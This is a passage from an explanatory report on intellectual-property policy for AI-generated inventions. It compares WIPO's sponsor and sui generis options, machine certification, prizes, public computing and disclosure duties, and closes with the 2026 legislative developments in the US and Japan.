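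It is hard to say how much steering should count. If any prompt is enough, the rule excludes nobody, but if the law requires real guidance, it excludes the work of the most independent agents, which causes the problem in the first place. WIPO's *Getting the Innovation Ecosystem Ready for AI* (2024), a guide from the United Nations agency for intellectual property, includes an option that avoids drawing this line. The patent would record the AI's contribution and name a "sponsor", such as the person or company that operated the system, who would be responsible for the application. A firm would then have less reason to falsely name a person as the inventor.

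Widening the rule on who counts as an inventor would mostly legalise patents that firms can already get past the Patent Office, making them harder to overturn in court. A customer who gives AlphaEvolve a starting algorithm and a goal might also qualify as an inventor, but would have little reason to patent a scheduling program that no competitor can see. The wider rule would also favour whoever can pose the most problems, since a laboratory with enough computing power could specify thousands and claim the answers. The DeepMind researchers warn against giving organisations with a lot of computing power too much influence.

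### A separate, shorter right

If AI makes inventing cheap, society may not need to offer inventors a 20-year monopoly. WIPO's guide therefore also considers a new right for AI inventions, with a shorter term, quicker examination and perhaps a duty to describe the algorithms and training data behind the result. Separate rights already exist for plant varieties and computer chip layouts.

De Rassenfosse, Jaffe and Wasserman, who made the "uneasy case" for patents in *AI-Generated Inventions*, oppose a separate right. They expect applicants to relabel their inventions to get the more favorable right. When the US Patent Office began giving business method applications a second review in 2000, applicants wrote their applications to avoid it. Lobbyists would also shape the law, because firms seeking special treatment have far more at stake than any member of the public. And a company developing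 a vaccine might choose between pharmacologists and an AI system based on the right each would bring, rather than on which would find the vaccine more efficiently.

Their last objection is that the TRIPS agreement on trade and intellectual property requires patents to last at least 20 years from filing. This is the weakest of their four objections, as they partly concede, because a right that is not a patent may fall outside the rule. The EU's database right, which is not a patent, has survived so far. The most serious objection is relabelling, because the Patent Office has no routine way to tell how an invention was made.

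A shorter right would also lead firms to disclose fewer secrets. If enforcement were poor, a laboratory that expected to keep a training method secret for a year would still choose a 20-year patent over secrecy, but it would choose secrecy over a five-year right.

De Rassenfosse and his co-authors suggest that the patent office could alternatively certify the inventing machine. If examiners found that a system reliably produced new and non-obvious inventions, they would presume that patents on its later inventions were valid. These quick patents could expire sooner, or the owner could be required to license them on fair terms, and the firm could still send any invention through ordinary examination. Nobody would have to decide what counts as AI. But the owner of a certified machine could build an enormous collection of patents, and would save ordinary patents, which are slower to get but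 stronger, for its best inventions.

### Leaving the results free for all

In *Who Holds the Right to Exclude for Machine Work Products?*, Gabison would give nobody a patent or copyright on what an AI system makes. The possible holders are the system's builder, its owner, its user and the machine itself. Rewarding the builder makes other people less keen to buy and use the system, while rewarding the user may lead to more inventions than are worth their cost. No default works for everyone, so Gabison would leave the parties to share the profits by contract. This would also save courts and patent offices the expense of measuring how much a human contributed to an invention.

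Gabison admits that AI weakens the alternatives to patents by making reverse engineering easier and shortening head starts, but argues that firms can find other ways to earn money, as IBM did by opening its Watson system to customers. That works for a laboratory that rents out its models, but not for a company that must pay for drug trials.

US law already comes close to this proposal for inventions that no person conceived. The proposal's limit is that people can't use an unprotected training method they don't know about, even though they are legally free to.

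Some Japanese firms want a narrower protection. In a study for the Japan Patent Office, researchers interviewed five legal experts and 11 companies and other organisations that use AI in research, invention or patent work. Most thought that anyone already using an AI-made invention should have the right to keep using it if somebody else later patents it, though some doubted that current law could support this. The rule seems fair, but it would encourage secrecy by reducing the fear that a rival will patent a secret method, which is one of the better reasons for *defensive publication*.

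### Paying for publication

In the earlier example of five laboratories, the one that found a cheaper production method earned about $25 million more by hiding it than by publishing, while publication would have saved the others $200 million. A $25 million prize would persuade a laboratory that already had the method to publish it, but would not persuade all five to start looking. Each would expect to spend $10 million for a one-in-five chance of earning $45 million, which is worth only $9 million. A prize of just over $30 million would cover the search and still be far less than the $200 million saved.

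To offer a prize, somebody usually has to describe the winning result in advance. The British Parliament did this in 1714 when it offered a reward for a way to find a ship's longitude, and the Clay Institute did it for the Navier–Stokes problem. No government can do it for a training method that nobody outside the laboratory has imagined. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* therefore discusses paying afterwards, since people agree more easily on what was valuable than on what will be. The laboratory would have to publish first and trust the judges to reward it fairly. The size of the prize is a harder obstacle, since no likely prize would match the $8 billion or so that a 1% gain in computing could be worth to Anthropic.

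Money works better for drugs, where testing is the expensive part. Donors have promised a minimum price for successful vaccines for poor countries, and they could do the same for a molecule, whether a person or an AI designed it. De Rassenfosse and his co-authors suggest that if AI ever made every promising compound known or easy to find, governments could auction the exclusive right to develop each one, as they auction radio frequencies. A company would then have protection from the start of its trials, whereas regulatory exclusivity begins only at approval. The government would need a way to take the right back from a winner that bought it only to block a competitor.

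Public computing would reduce secrecy indirectly. If a sixth, publicly funded laboratory searched for the production method as hard as each of the other five and published its results, the method would become public after five years on average, even if every firm hid it. The laboratory would have to match a firm's spending, which is $10 million a year in this example and would be far more for frontier AI.

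### Ordering firms to disclose

Abbott and *AI-Generated Inventions* both say that patent applicants should have to disclose AI's part in an invention. Disclosure would show how common AI-made inventions are, which nobody can measure at present. But under current US law, an applicant who disclosed this honestly could lose the patent, so the duty would push some firms to lie and others to keep the invention secret. The duty makes sense only if the law also grants some right in AI-made inventions.

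This duty would not apply to firms that never apply for a patent, and the new state laws on AI do not impose a similar one. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. California's SB 53 already requires published frameworks and incident reports within 15 days. Neither law requires a developer to report a better training method or a new attack on a cipher merely because its model found one.

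Lawmakers could require confidential reports of a narrow class of discoveries, such as those that break widely used encryption. Officials would learn of these discoveries without relying on companies to volunteer them, but competitors would learn nothing. A duty to publish would go further, and the government might have to compensate firms for it. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court treated trade secrets as property and held that revealing data the government had promised to keep confidential could require compensation. A general duty to publish would also discourage firms from searching, because each would pay for research that all could use. Inspectors would also struggle to detect a method that a firm runs only on its own computers.

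### Bills and consultations in 2026

Congress does not seem close to changing the inventor rule. IPO's *119th Congress — IP Legislation Overview* (2026), a trade association's list of bills as of 12 August, has no bill on AI inventorship. It does include the Patent Eligibility Restoration Act, which was still in committee in both chambers after a Senate hearing on 14 July.

For algorithms, this bill matters more than the rules on inventorship. It would replace the exceptions to patentability that judges have created, including the one behind *Alice*, with a fixed list of exclusions (Donaldson 2026, *Is the 4th Time a Charm?*). Some witnesses told the senators that American innovation is thriving without the bill. Under it, the delivery company with a better way to plan routes could more easily patent the process, provided a person had conceived it. But a company that runs the algorithm on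 its own server could rarely catch an infringer, so it would usually still prefer secrecy.

Japan has gone further in reopening the question. In January 2025 its Intellectual Property High Court (2025) rejected Thaler's argument that an application need not name an inventor, and left the treatment of AI inventions to the legislature. According to LexBlog, the government then sought views on patent inventorship, among other subjects, in a consultation on its 2026 intellectual property programme that closed on 7 January. MLex's *Japan patent panel to revisit AI, cross-border invention rules* reports that Japan's patent policy panel will take up AI-related rules next.
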